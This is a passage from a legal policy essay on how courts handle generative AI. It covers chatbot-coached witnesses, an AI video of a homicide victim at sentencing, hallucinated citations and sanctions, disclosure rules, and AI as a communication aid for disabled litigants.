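
Even so, the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main account to the police in a recorded interview, apparently some years before the trial and long before they used the AI, so a jury would need to be suspicious only of the answers in cross-examination. The judges also saw an advantage over human coaching, because the jury could read every word of the exchange with the chatbot. When a person coaches a witness in private, nobody can discover exactly what the coach suggested.

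That second reason supports disclosure as a remedy for coaching, but not as permission for it. The judges still said that coaching witnesses is not permitted "by any means". But once a witness has broken the rule, a full record of the conversation may allow the trial to continue. Stopping the case to punish the breach would have denied the complainant and the public a verdict because a frightened person asked a chatbot for help.

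The judges may have been a little too confident in juries. They relied on a passage from *Momodou* about juries leaning over backwards to prevent unfairness. A 2006 review of 48 studies by Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors after a judge told them to disregard it, although explaining why seemed to help. The jury in this case would have an easier task, because it would have to weigh the coaching rather than forget it. The defence's better argument was that no jury could measure how far the suggested answers had affected the evidence. The recorded police interview largely solves that problem for this complainant. It would not help with a witness who first gave a full account after weeks of talking to a chatbot, and the judges accepted that a court might have to consider excluding the evidence in an extreme case.

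They ended by saying that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence. Read literally, this goes further than the ban on coaching. The law firm Dechert points out that English practice allows independent familiarisation, which teaches witnesses the basics of giving evidence. A nervous person might reasonably ask a chatbot who will be in the room and whether they can request a break. But their next message may be about the evidence itself, and no trainer is there to refuse to discuss it. Avoiding chatbots is sensible advice for most witnesses, provided someone else can answer the harmless questions.

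### A labelled video of a dead man

Unlike the cases discussed so far, the video of Christopher Pelkey involved AI that announced itself from the start. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey dead during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which her brother's likeness spoke to the court, using words she had written. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the appeal judges' description of the video. The figure began by explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. Later it told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

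"I loved that AI," Judge Todd Lang said, adding that he felt the forgiveness was genuine and reflected the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, so on appeal Horcasitas had to meet the demanding standard of showing fundamental error. On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals found that he had. They upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing.

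The label did not cure the problem because it explained how the video was made, while the judges objected to whose thoughts the video presented. They wrote that it showed Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". If Wales herself had said that her brother would have forgiven his killer, Judge Lang could have considered how well she knew him. When Pelkey's face and voice expressed forgiveness instead, her belief reached the judge as if it were Pelkey's own statement. In the appeal judges' words, the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim himself thought.

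The video also undermined its own disclosure. The figure said it was a recreation, but then told the court that it was "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been. The judges cited that claim and wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

Judge Lang's reaction is good evidence that the risk is real. The AI was accurately labeled, and Lang plainly knew what he was watching. Yet he took the script as a sign of what Pelkey wanted, remarking, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", although Pelkey had died more than three years earlier and had asked for nothing.

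The prosecution and the family had a reasonable argument for allowing the video. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they described it as clearly credited to Pelkey's sister, Wales, and no different from other videos that families show at sentencing. The state added that the script reflected what Wales sincerely believed and was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read to the court. But that is a reason to read Pelkey's own words to the court, not to present a script that is only consistent with them. The appeal judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video, so they were not trying to keep emotion or moving pictures out of sentencing.

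The judges' finding that the video made the sentence unfair is harder to assess. A figure that preached forgiveness seems more likely to help a defendant than to harm him, yet Horcasitas received more than the prosecutors had requested. Perhaps seeing Pelkey apparently alive made his death feel like a greater loss. But his real relatives could have had the same effect. CBS News reported that they had asked for the maximum sentence, and that they and their friends had sent the judge nearly 50 letters. Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the ruling refer to it several times. The judges conceded that the record did not show precisely how the video affected the sentence, but said there was no question that it had played a role. Their objection to attributing invented words to a dead man is much stronger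 than the evidence that those words lengthened Horcasitas's sentence.

Banning this use limits the family less than it may seem. Wales said she respected the ruling and was prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, which had no firm date as of early October. The judge would then hear the message from its author. Trial judges in Arizona must follow the ruling unless the state's Supreme Court decides otherwise.

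The ruling does not ban every labelled avatar. Pelkey was dead, so he could not approve or correct the script, and nobody could ask him whether he meant it. Dewald was alive and had chosen his own argument, so an avatar clearly labelled as reciting his words would not have invented anyone's views. A court might still refuse to watch it, but it would need a different reason.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would do little about any of these cases. KVIA reported in 2025 that a federal judicial panel had advanced the draft, which would hold AI-generated evidence to the reliability standards for human expert witnesses. It covers machine output offered as expert evidence without an expert to explain it, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed. It would not stop a witness of fact from repeating a chatbot's suggestions, because that witness is not offering an expert opinion. It would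 not apply to the Pelkey video either, because federal evidence rules do not govern Arizona's courts and generally do not apply at sentencing hearings even in federal court. The rules committee accepted public comments on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

### A lawyer reading from his phone

A ban is harder to justify for lawyers, because no court needs a lawyer's memory of events. The Illinois hearing in November 2026 shows how far the argument for prohibition extends. Darren Huffman had sued US Steel, alleging that it failed to accommodate his disability and then retaliated against him for suing. *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官* (伊文, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, reports that Huffman's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, sometimes paused for 20 to 30 seconds while his phone produced an answer to one of Judge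 Rosenstengel's questions.

After Applewhite admitted he was using AI, the judge told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on as before. From then on, the use was disclosed and the judge still found it unacceptable. *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system was offline and drew on a decade of case records, which makes it a more careful choice than an ordinary chatbot. Applewhite also argued that such tools help workers, who are usually the weaker side, pursue their rights.

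Rosenstengel's most persuasive complaint was that she saw no sign that Applewhite had considered whether the AI's answers were accurate or whether the arguments helped his client, Huffman. A client hires a lawyer partly to make those judgments. They matter especially in oral argument, because judges often ask whether a lawyer will concede a point, and a concession can bind the client. A lawyer who reads from a screen without thinking could concede part of the case without noticing, and telling the judge about the AI does not protect the client from this.

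She also treated oral argument as a live exchange that tests the lawyer's own analysis. A judge does learn a lot from seeing which objections a lawyer can answer. But the judge wants to know whether the argument is sound, and that doesn't depend on who thought of it. Senior lawyers regularly read out notes that junior colleagues pass them during a hearing, and nobody thinks this ruins the argument. The senior lawyer usually reads the note first, though, and decides whether to use it. Applewhite apparently didn't, and a lawyer who recited a colleague's notes without checking them first would deserve the same criticism.

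The judge's further point, that ChatGPT and similar products are not licensed to practise law, adds little because Applewhite was licensed and he was the one addressing the court.

There is also no evidence that the AI changed the result. Huffman lost, but Rosenstengel said his lawyer's use of AI had not affected her ruling. A witness's use of AI damages the evidence itself, whereas in Applewhite's case the judge could still read the law and the record and reach her own decision. That difference supports a complete ban on using AI to supply a witness's answers and a much narrower rule for advocates, who should not present any argument they have not considered and adopted as their own.

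Her reasons fit self-represented litigants even less well, although her new rule covers them too. They have no professional licence and no client to protect, and English courts have long let a McKenzie friend whisper advice to them. If a judge's question overwhelms a litigant, reading out a chatbot's reply may waste the court's time and may damage a good case with a bad answer, but without the chatbot the litigant may have no answer at all.

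### Captions, interpreters and speech devices

The main objection to absolute bans is that they cover people nobody meant to stop, such as the litigant whose phone reads his typed sentences aloud. The sentence that Wilkins quotes from Rosenstengel's rule makes no exception for disability. Its words "during trial" also apply to people who are not speaking, so a deaf lawyer who follows a witness's answers through automatic captions would break the rule, because modern captioning software uses AI to recognise speech.

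The sentence is also broader than the judge's reasons for it. Davis reports that the judge distinguished Applewhite's behaviour from using AI "merely to expedite his search through the record", but the rule forbids that search too. She could presumably allow an exception, but a litigant who relies on a captioning app would first have to realise that "AI" covers it and then ask permission to use it to follow the trial. This is an awkward result, because the rule came out of a lawsuit about failing to accommodate a disability.

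Bans on devices have the same weakness. Some smart glasses display captions for deaf wearers, so a court that banned all smart glasses because of Jakstys would exclude people who need them to follow the proceedings. The ban would also fail to cover a witness who received answers through an earpiece.

Interpreters offer a better model. English courts let witnesses testify in their native language even if they know some English, so that they can understand the questions and answer accurately. An interpreter replaces every word the witness says, which changes far more than most AI polishing does. Courts accept this because the interpreter's job is to convey the witness's meaning and add nothing to it.

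That permission can be abused, as the High Court found in the Oneta trial. Another witness, Donatas Bubnelis, had lived in Britain for over 15 years and once corrected the interpreter's translation. Judge Agnello concluded that he understood the questions in English and was using the time the interpreter took to compose his answers. She took this into account when deciding whether to believe him, but did not limit anyone else's right to an interpreter.

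Machine translation needs more caution than human interpretation. A court interpreter swears to translate faithfully and can ask a witness to clarify an ambiguous phrase. A language model may produce a smoother sentence that omits the witness's "I think", which changes the evidence. This risk is a reason to test the software and keep a recording of the original words, but not to treat a witness who needs translation like one who is receiving answers from an AI.

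It is better to define the ban by what the AI contributes. A court could forbid any person or software from supplying the substance of a witness's answer during questioning. That rule would have stopped Jakstys whether the voice in his glasses came from a lawyer or from ChatGPT, and it would still allow captions and text-to-speech. American accommodation law would probably permit such a limit, because it does not require changes that would fundamentally alter a proceeding, as letting a witness repeat someone else's answers under cross-examination would.

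Supporters of a flat ban can fairly answer that it is easier to enforce, because a court officer can see a phone but not whether it is displaying captions or answers. The sensible compromise is to keep phones and smart glasses out of the witness box unless the judge has approved them beforehand. A witness who needs a device would have to disclose what it does to get approval, and the judge could have someone check it and switch off any function that suggests answers.

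Even a well-drafted ban is hard to enforce against lawyers, because a judge can see that a lawyer is reading from a screen but not whether the lawyer has thought about the words and decided to stand behind them. Faster software will also shorten the pauses that gave Applewhite away.

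## The case for holding the speaker responsible instead

Even if a judge cannot tell whether a lawyer has thought about the words on a screen, the judge can still hold the lawyer responsible for them. Some people would make this the only rule, for written documents as well as speech, and would not ask about the tools the lawyer used.

Courts have long treated human help this way. A barrister who adopts a junior's draft cannot blame the junior when it misstates the law. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made reasonable inquiries and that its legal arguments have some basis in law, whoever drafted it. The High Court in London applied the same principle to AI in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025). A solicitor had put 45 citations before the court, and 18 of the cases did not exist. His client had found the citations with AI tools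 and accepted the blame. The judges still referred the solicitor to his regulator, because a lawyer who relies on a client's legal research has to check it.

People can be held responsible for what they submit to a court even when AI does the drafting. The Civil Justice Council describes an English firm, Garfield Law, whose AI platform drafts simple court documents. The solicitors' regulator required the firm to designate solicitors who remain accountable for the work. If a document is wrong, the court knows whom to blame, so a note saying that AI drafted it would add little.

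Supporters of this position also expect judges to learn little from routine declarations. Suppose that one lawyer's research database summarises cases with AI and her word processor suggests the odd sentence, while another lawyer asks a chatbot for a whole brief and files it unread. Both would make the same declaration, so the judge could not tell from it which brief to distrust. A more detailed form could distinguish them, but the council feared that it would prompt more questions and cause delay. It also thought that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

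Requiring a declaration also discourages legitimate uses of AI if judges are more suspicious of documents that declare it. A lawyer might then give up software that finds mistakes or lowers the client's bill.

Holding the speaker responsible assumes that someone will notice when the content is wrong. That is a reasonable assumption for legal argument, because anyone with access to a law library can look up a citation. But a witness's memory can't be checked this way. If a chatbot has improved a witness's evidence, the witness may never face consequences, because nobody else can see what changed.

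### The English reports of 2026

The Civil Justice Council accepted the responsibility argument for lawyers but rejected it for witnesses. Its working group made 15 recommendations in October 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defence, or in skeleton arguments, which outline the legal points, nor would they have to name their tools. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that the group decided against making parties ask permission to use AI.

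Instead, a practice direction, which supplements the court rules, would restate lawyers' existing duty to verify what they file and explain the penalties for misusing AI. Those penalties already range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The profession's regulators would look into writing joint guidance and adding AI to lawyers' training. The law firm Reed Smith reports a strong consensus in the consultation that existing professional duties were enough for advocacy documents. Many respondents were presumably lawyers, who would have had to make the declarations.

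The group kept a declaration for witnesses of fact but changed what it covers. In February, the council had sorted AI uses by function, exempting administrative ones such as transcription and spell checking. A lawyer would still have had to declare that AI had not generated or even rephrased the evidence.

The October version is a declaration by the witness, and it instead covers whether AI influenced the substance of the statement. The group's concern, as Legal Futures quotes it, was "the result of such use", so the declaration doesn't rule out any particular program. A witness can dictate a statement to transcription software or have its grammar corrected, as long as the substance remains their own.

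This is the better test, because the same program can be harmless in one statement and harmful in another. Transcription software that records "I did see him" when the witness said "I didn't" reverses the witness's evidence, yet in February the council would have exempted it because it is transcription software. The council had itself noted that no general rule requires lawyers to check automatic transcripts, and that an AI-drafted statement could mislead the court unless lawyers keep notes or a recording of the interview.

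However, the new wording is harder to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' complaints that even routine preparation and research might count as influence. A witness who asks a chatbot what day of the week March 4, 2022 was, and then remembers that the meeting was on a Friday, has in some sense let AI influence the statement, but a paper calendar would have had the same effect. The practice direction could address this by making the test whether the AI supplied or altered something that the witness presents as their own recollection.

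A witness who signs the declaration may also not know what software was used, because solicitors usually draft witness statements in England. Under the February proposal, the lawyer, who would know, would make the declaration. It would be safer for the witness and the lawyer each to make one covering their own part in the drafting. Even then, an honest witness who has discussed the events with a chatbot may not realise that the conversation changed their memory, which was the difficulty in *R v FGD*.

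Expert witnesses may let AI shape the substance of their evidence, but they would have to declare it. AI can be a legitimate part of how an expert reaches an opinion if the other side has a chance to test it. The declaration would need enough detail for opponents and the court to scrutinise the evidence. In February, the council wanted experts to identify every AI tool they used, except administrative ones. The working group now expects them to name the tool only in exceptional cases, and to focus on how they used it and why that use was appropriate.

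Experts have already had such accidents. The council cites *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), in which a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert declaration on deepfakes because AI had added references to nonexistent articles. The expert was Jeff Hancock, a co-author of *AI-Mediated Communication*, so knowing the subject well evidently does not always prevent such errors. The council also cites a survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said in 2025 that they had used AI in that role.

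*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, told a conference of experts in November to start disclosing their AI use at once rather than wait for the new rule. They should raise any planned use with the solicitors who instruct them, even if the instructions do not mention AI, and can expect searching questions in cross-examination if they fail to disclose it properly. Her advice isn't binding, but a sensible expert will follow it.

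A case Smith discussed shows why holding experts responsible afterwards is not enough. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to generate a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give that work considerable weight, so the court lost much of the value of an assessment it had been relying on. If the social worker had disclosed the plan to use AI at the start, the solicitors could have objected before the work was done.

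### Courts that ask and courts that do not

American judges began asking lawyers about AI in May 2023, when Brantley Starr, a federal judge in northern Texas, ordered them to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human would check whatever it had drafted. Other judges then issued their own orders. The Civil Justice Council found no international consensus among the rules courts have made since. These rules differ mainly in how much a filer must disclose without being asked.

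| Court | What a filer must say about AI |
|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas (local rule, 2024) | A notice on the first page of a brief; details of which parts only if the judge asks |
| Magistrate Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania (order, 2025) | Which portions, which tool and how the filer used it, with a certificate that every citation is accurate |
| Federal Court of Canada (notice, revised 2024) | A declaration in the first paragraph if the document contains AI-generated content |
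| Supreme Court of New South Wales (practice note) | In argument prepared with AI, confirmation that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant; in witness statements, a statement that AI did not generate the content |
| Singapore (court guide) | Nothing, unless the court asks |
| Illinois Supreme Court (policy, 2025) | Nothing in a pleading |

The Canadian notice leaves out voice recognition and document editing, much as the English council did in February. New South Wales comes closest to the English line between argument and evidence but is stricter. A party there may seek permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit to a witness statement, but only in exceptional cases. Illinois relies almost entirely on holding the speaker responsible. Its Supreme Court told state judges to expect lawyers and litigants to use AI, and not to discourage it, so long as its use meets the usual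 legal and ethical standards. The policy does not bind federal judges who sit in Illinois, so Judge Rosenstengel could ban AI from oral argument there.

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, considered requiring everyone who files there to submit a certificate about AI, but decided against it. The federal trial court for Northern Texas, which is in the same circuit, still requires its first-page notice. A lawyer who wins a case there with an AI-assisted brief must therefore disclose the AI to the trial court, but not when defending the result on appeal. The appeal judges do not appear to lose anything by not knowing.

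The useful part of Judge Arteaga's order is the certificate that every citation is accurate, and a court can require that without mentioning AI. At least one American state has made a similar rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 amendment to the state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule covers a lawyer who copied a false citation from an old brief as well as one who took it from a chatbot, and courts can apply it without deciding what counts as AI. A lawyer who signs out of habit might stop to think before certifying something so specific, even if critics can fairly say that a signature already implies it.

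### What courts punish when citations are false

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known record of legal authorities invented by AI. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. On October 12, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a count by Vaquill, a legal data company. It had listed about 1,600 when Charlotin spoke to the news agency AFP in June. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

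The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when the airline first questioned the citations. He based his finding of bad faith on their "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court.

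Later courts have mostly followed that pattern. In Colorado, Zachariah Crabill discovered his false citations before a hearing, didn't tell the judge and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges said the sanction might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised in their motion to correct the mistakes.

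A judge can easily say afterwards that honesty would have helped. A Delaware case is slightly better evidence that it does, because three lawyers shared responsibility for the same brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third took responsibility for the errors, but he had also received the brief at the last minute, so he may have avoided a sanction partly because he was less to blame.

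As of October, the largest American penalty involving a lawyer in Charlotin's database was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. After the other side objected, the plaintiffs' lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. The judge called this a cover-up. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* lists other violations, including a false word count, and notes that the court struck the plaintiffs' briefs and permanently dismissed their claims. The penalty was therefore for much more than using AI, and for more than inventing cases.

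Other courts have also become harsher:

- In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to Ontario's legal regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.
- In New York, a federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.
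- In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. It fined him and referred him to the state bar, in what Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* presents as a case of a lawyer who would not apologise.

Lawyers get into trouble for false content, and what they do once someone notices greatly affects how much trouble they face. The use of AI has itself mattered little. In about four-fifths of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". Courts have punished lawyers without knowing which program they used, and knowing has rarely made a difference. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, and the appeal judges said that the risk of errors remained even with trusted suppliers.

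This is good support for the responsibility position, but the evidence is biased because the database includes only cases in which something went wrong. It would exclude a case in which a court reprimanded a lawyer for failing to declare AI use in an accurate brief, and in most courts nobody would have discovered that failure.

*Lnu* also shows that holding the speaker responsible includes a duty to disclose. The Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer who learns of an error must immediately tell the court and the other side, and disclose the source of the error. If the source is a chatbot, the court needs to know because other citations in the same brief may also be false. So even a court that doesn't want routine declarations about AI may want to be told about its use once a mistake is discovered.

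It is less clear that punishment prevents new cases. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The rate per AI-assisted filing could still have fallen, because AI use grew enormously over the same period and judges learned what to look for, but nobody knows how many such filings there are. Lawyers can hardly have missed the news about *Mata*, yet hundreds have since made a similar mistake. The usual penalty is modest. The median is $3,000 among entries with a dollar figure, and the database records a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries.

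Heavy penalties can also punish the wrong person. When a judge dismisses a case because a lawyer invented citations, the client loses the claim, even if the client didn't know about them. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations, "because they were right on the merits". Deciding the case on its merits seems fairer when the judge can punish the lawyer separately.

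### Litigants with no licence to lose

Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, more than lawyers do. A judge cannot refer them to a regulator or suspend them from practice, and many could not pay a large fine. They may also be less to blame, since lawyers are trained to check citations, while a tenant facing eviction may never have heard that a chatbot can invent a case.

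The existing sanctions tend to be either mild or severe. Charlotin records two examples from July 30, 2025. A federal court in northern Florida gave a self-represented litigant a second warning over an invented case. In an English family case, a judge ordered a self-represented father to pay £5,900 in costs, partly because his written arguments relied on numerous fake authorities. Courts can also go further, as when one dismissed the Mendones lawsuit because of fabricated videos. A second warning suggests that the first did not work, but dismissing a sound claim over a false citation would do more harm than the offence.

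Some courts have extended the responsibility rule to litigants without lawyers. In December 2023, the federal court for eastern Texas adopted a local rule under which these litigants remain responsible for documents produced with tools such as ChatGPT and must verify the content. The rule also includes a useful warning that the output may be inaccurate. The duty to verify is fair in principle, but a person who cannot afford a lawyer may also lack access to a good legal database, and may not know whether a real case still represents the law.

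The Civil Justice Council left these litigants out of its February proposals. It thought that requiring them to declare AI use might at least alert the court to possible errors, but that they might ignore the requirement. It also did not want to discourage a tool that helps people use the courts. The October report recommended urgent work on guidance for them. Its chair, Sir Colin Birss, has suggested a strict page limit for litigants' outlines of their cases, because judges are struggling with claims drafted by AI. Length is a separate problem from false citations. Chatbots make it easy to produce fifty pages of plausible argument, and somebody has to read them even if every citation is real.

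Canada's Federal Court does require self-represented litigants to declare any use of AI, with the result the English council predicted. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025), a man representing himself filed a motion that relied on non-existent authorities and did not declare his use of AI. The court removed the motion from its file. Litigants who don't know that their citations are false are also unlikely to know about the court's notice requiring the declaration.

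A question on the filing form would reach more self-represented litigants than a notice on a court's website. The form could ask whether AI helped write the argument and require a link to, or a copy of, each case cited. A litigant who tries to find a copy of an invented case will discover the problem before the judge does. The question about AI is still useful because court staff can use the answer to decide which papers to check first, and the judge can explain the risk to the litigant instead of punishing them. Lawyers can reasonably say that their signature makes the question unnecessary, but courts can rely much less on a self-represented litigant's signature.

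Any question about whether a litigant used AI would have to be neutral in tone. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin, who has probably seen more of these mistakes than anyone, still thinks AI has improved access to justice. English guidance to judges acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have. If they believe that admitting they used one will make them lose, they will keep using it and deny it.

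## The case for treating AI as a communication aid

Some litigants deny using AI partly to keep a diagnosis private. If they admit using it, the judge or the other side may ask why they needed it, and a truthful answer would reveal the diagnosis.

People who see AI as a communication aid think that judges write rules about it for people who could speak unaided but take a shortcut, and overlook people who struggle to speak. Motor neurone disease gradually takes away the muscle control needed for speech. Aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, can leave people knowing what they mean but unable to find the words. People who stutter may know which word they want but be unable to say it, and people with severe anxiety may talk freely at home but fall silent in front of a judge. For some of these people, AI may be the only practical way to speak for themselves at a hearing.

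The principle is older than generative AI. The National Joint Committee for the Communication Needs of Persons with Severe Disabilities, a coalition of American professional and advocacy groups, first published a Communication Bill of Rights in 1992. The 2016 revision includes a right to working communication devices at all times. On that view, a judge who tells a litigant to put away a speech app comes close to gagging them.

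In *The AI Ramp Doctrine*, Strickland, an autistic litigant with a federal civil rights case against Ramsey County, extends the principle to chatbots. Strickland calls generative AI a "cognitive ramp" into a legal system built for people who process dense text quickly and hold many details in mind, and used it to interpret conflicting orders, reconstruct a timeline and draft motions. Strickland says the disability coordinator had refused to help and state courts had muted Strickland's microphone during hearings. The paper objects that courts discredit a filing once a disabled person discloses how they wrote it, but it does not ask for a right to hide the AI.

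The comparison with a ramp fits some of these uses better than others. A wheelchair ramp gets someone into the courtroom and then plays no part in the hearing. Software that rewrites a court order in plain language does much the same. Software that drafts a motion does some of the litigant's work, but so would a lawyer, and the judge can assess the motion without knowing who wrote it. The comparison fails if the software answers questions about what the litigant saw.

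Disability may be common among people who represent themselves in court. *Redefining Access to Justice for Self-Represented Litigants with Disabilities* (Howorth, 2025) cites a Canadian support project's survey from 2021 to 2023 in which 43% of self-represented litigants identified as having a disability. People who contact a support project are probably not typical of all litigants, but even half that share would be too many to treat as exceptions.

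### Jennifer Wexton's voice

Jennifer Wexton, then a Democratic US representative from Virginia, announced in April 2023 that she had Parkinson's disease. Five months later, she said she instead had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare and more aggressive disorder. As her speech deteriorated, she began giving House speeches through an ordinary text-to-speech app. ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* reports that ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, saw her using the app and offered to build a model of her old voice. Her staff sent the company more than an hour of recordings.

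Wexton types what she wants to say, moves the text around with a stylus and presses play. The AI only converts her text into speech. The process is slow, so the Associated Press sent her some questions before an interview to give her time to type her answers.

On July 25, 2024, Rep. Jennifer Wexton used an AI clone of her voice for a speech on the House floor and told her colleagues that they were hearing a "very impressive AI recreation of my voice". Michigan Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024) quotes another Virginia Democrat, Don Beyer, who called it "a good deepfake". Wexton said she valued the clone because "it reminds listeners that I am still me".

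Wexton had announced her illness more than a year before her speech, so saying that the voice was AI revealed nothing new about her health. Her colleagues already knew and liked her, and nobody in the chamber was deciding whether to believe her. Supporters of always disclosing could cite her speech as an example of how easy disclosure is, but a tenant whom the judge has never met has none of these advantages.

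The older app did not need an announcement, because anyone could hear that a machine was speaking. Jori Fleisher, a doctor who directs a centre for patients with Wexton's disorder, told the Associated Press that sounding like a computer "perpetuates the stigma" and leads many of them to withdraw from other people. A good voice clone spares them this stigma partly because listeners stop noticing it, so requiring them to announce it removes some of the benefit. Not everyone wants a natural voice, though. Stephen Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, kept his robotic voice long after better ones existed because he had come to identify with it.

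Wexton also supported safeguards. She called her new voice "humanizing" but potentially dangerous, and her office let only three people use it. The danger is that someone else will use the voice to impersonate her. Announcing that her voice is AI-generated does little to prevent this, because an impostor would not make the announcement. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested instead that voice-cloning companies verify their customers' identities and attach to each piece of audio a record of how it was made.

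### Disclosure and disbelief

Wexton's listeners accepted that she was ill. According to Howorth, people with invisible disabilities often have to disclose them to get help, and may face stigma, disbelief or even retaliation when they do.

5 Essex Chambers' *Dyslexia and a fair hearing before the Employment Tribunal* (2023) describes an example of such disbelief by an English employment tribunal. Ms Habib said during her hearing that dyslexia was making it hard to follow. The tribunal thought her difficulties were inconsistent and concluded that she was partly performing and exaggerating them. It then found that she had behaved the same way towards her employer, so her disability also counted against her on the facts of her case. She won her appeal.

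A worse example is the case of Linda Reed, who represented herself in a personal injury trial in a Chicago state court. She had tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that caused involuntary movements of her mouth and sometimes left her mute, especially under stress. According to Posner's (2015) opinion for a federal appeals court in *Linda Reed v. State of Illinois*, the trial judge refused her a microphone and an interpreter who could put her indistinct speech into clear words. By her account, which the appeal judges had to accept at that stage, he told her to "hurry up" and moved on when she took ten seconds to answer a question. He later explained that he had mistaken some of her longest pauses for indecision.

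AI gives sceptics another reason to doubt people who write better than they speak. Vu (2025), a lawyer writing about disability lawsuits by people without lawyers, lists written work that does not match a plaintiff's spoken English among the "tell-tale signs" of AI use. The Law Gazette reports that an English employment judge found a claimant's ChatGPT-assisted documents more relevant than her vague oral arguments and had "a strong feeling" that she did not understand her own claim. Such suspicions may often be right, but someone with a stutter or severe anxiety may write much better than they speak without any help from AI. A judge who treats that difference as a sign of cheating will penalise them for their disability.

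Explaining a disability can also protect the speaker. Linda Reed asked the trial judge to tell the jury about her disorder so they would not think she was misbehaving. He told them only that she had a speech impediment. The dissenting appeal judge pointed out that Reed had used the same phrase, and that the trial judge had reminded jurors several times not to hold it against her. In a 2017 experiment by Courtney Byrd and colleagues, people who watched videos of speakers who stutter were more likely to see the speaker as friendly and confident if the speaker mentioned the stutter first.

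This weakens the argument that disclosure is always harmful. But Reed and the speakers in the experiment's videos were explaining a disability, not AI, and Reed chose to ask for the explanation. Supporters of the accessibility position can accept all of this and still object to a rule that makes people explain themselves when they judge that doing so will hurt them.

### What Title II requires

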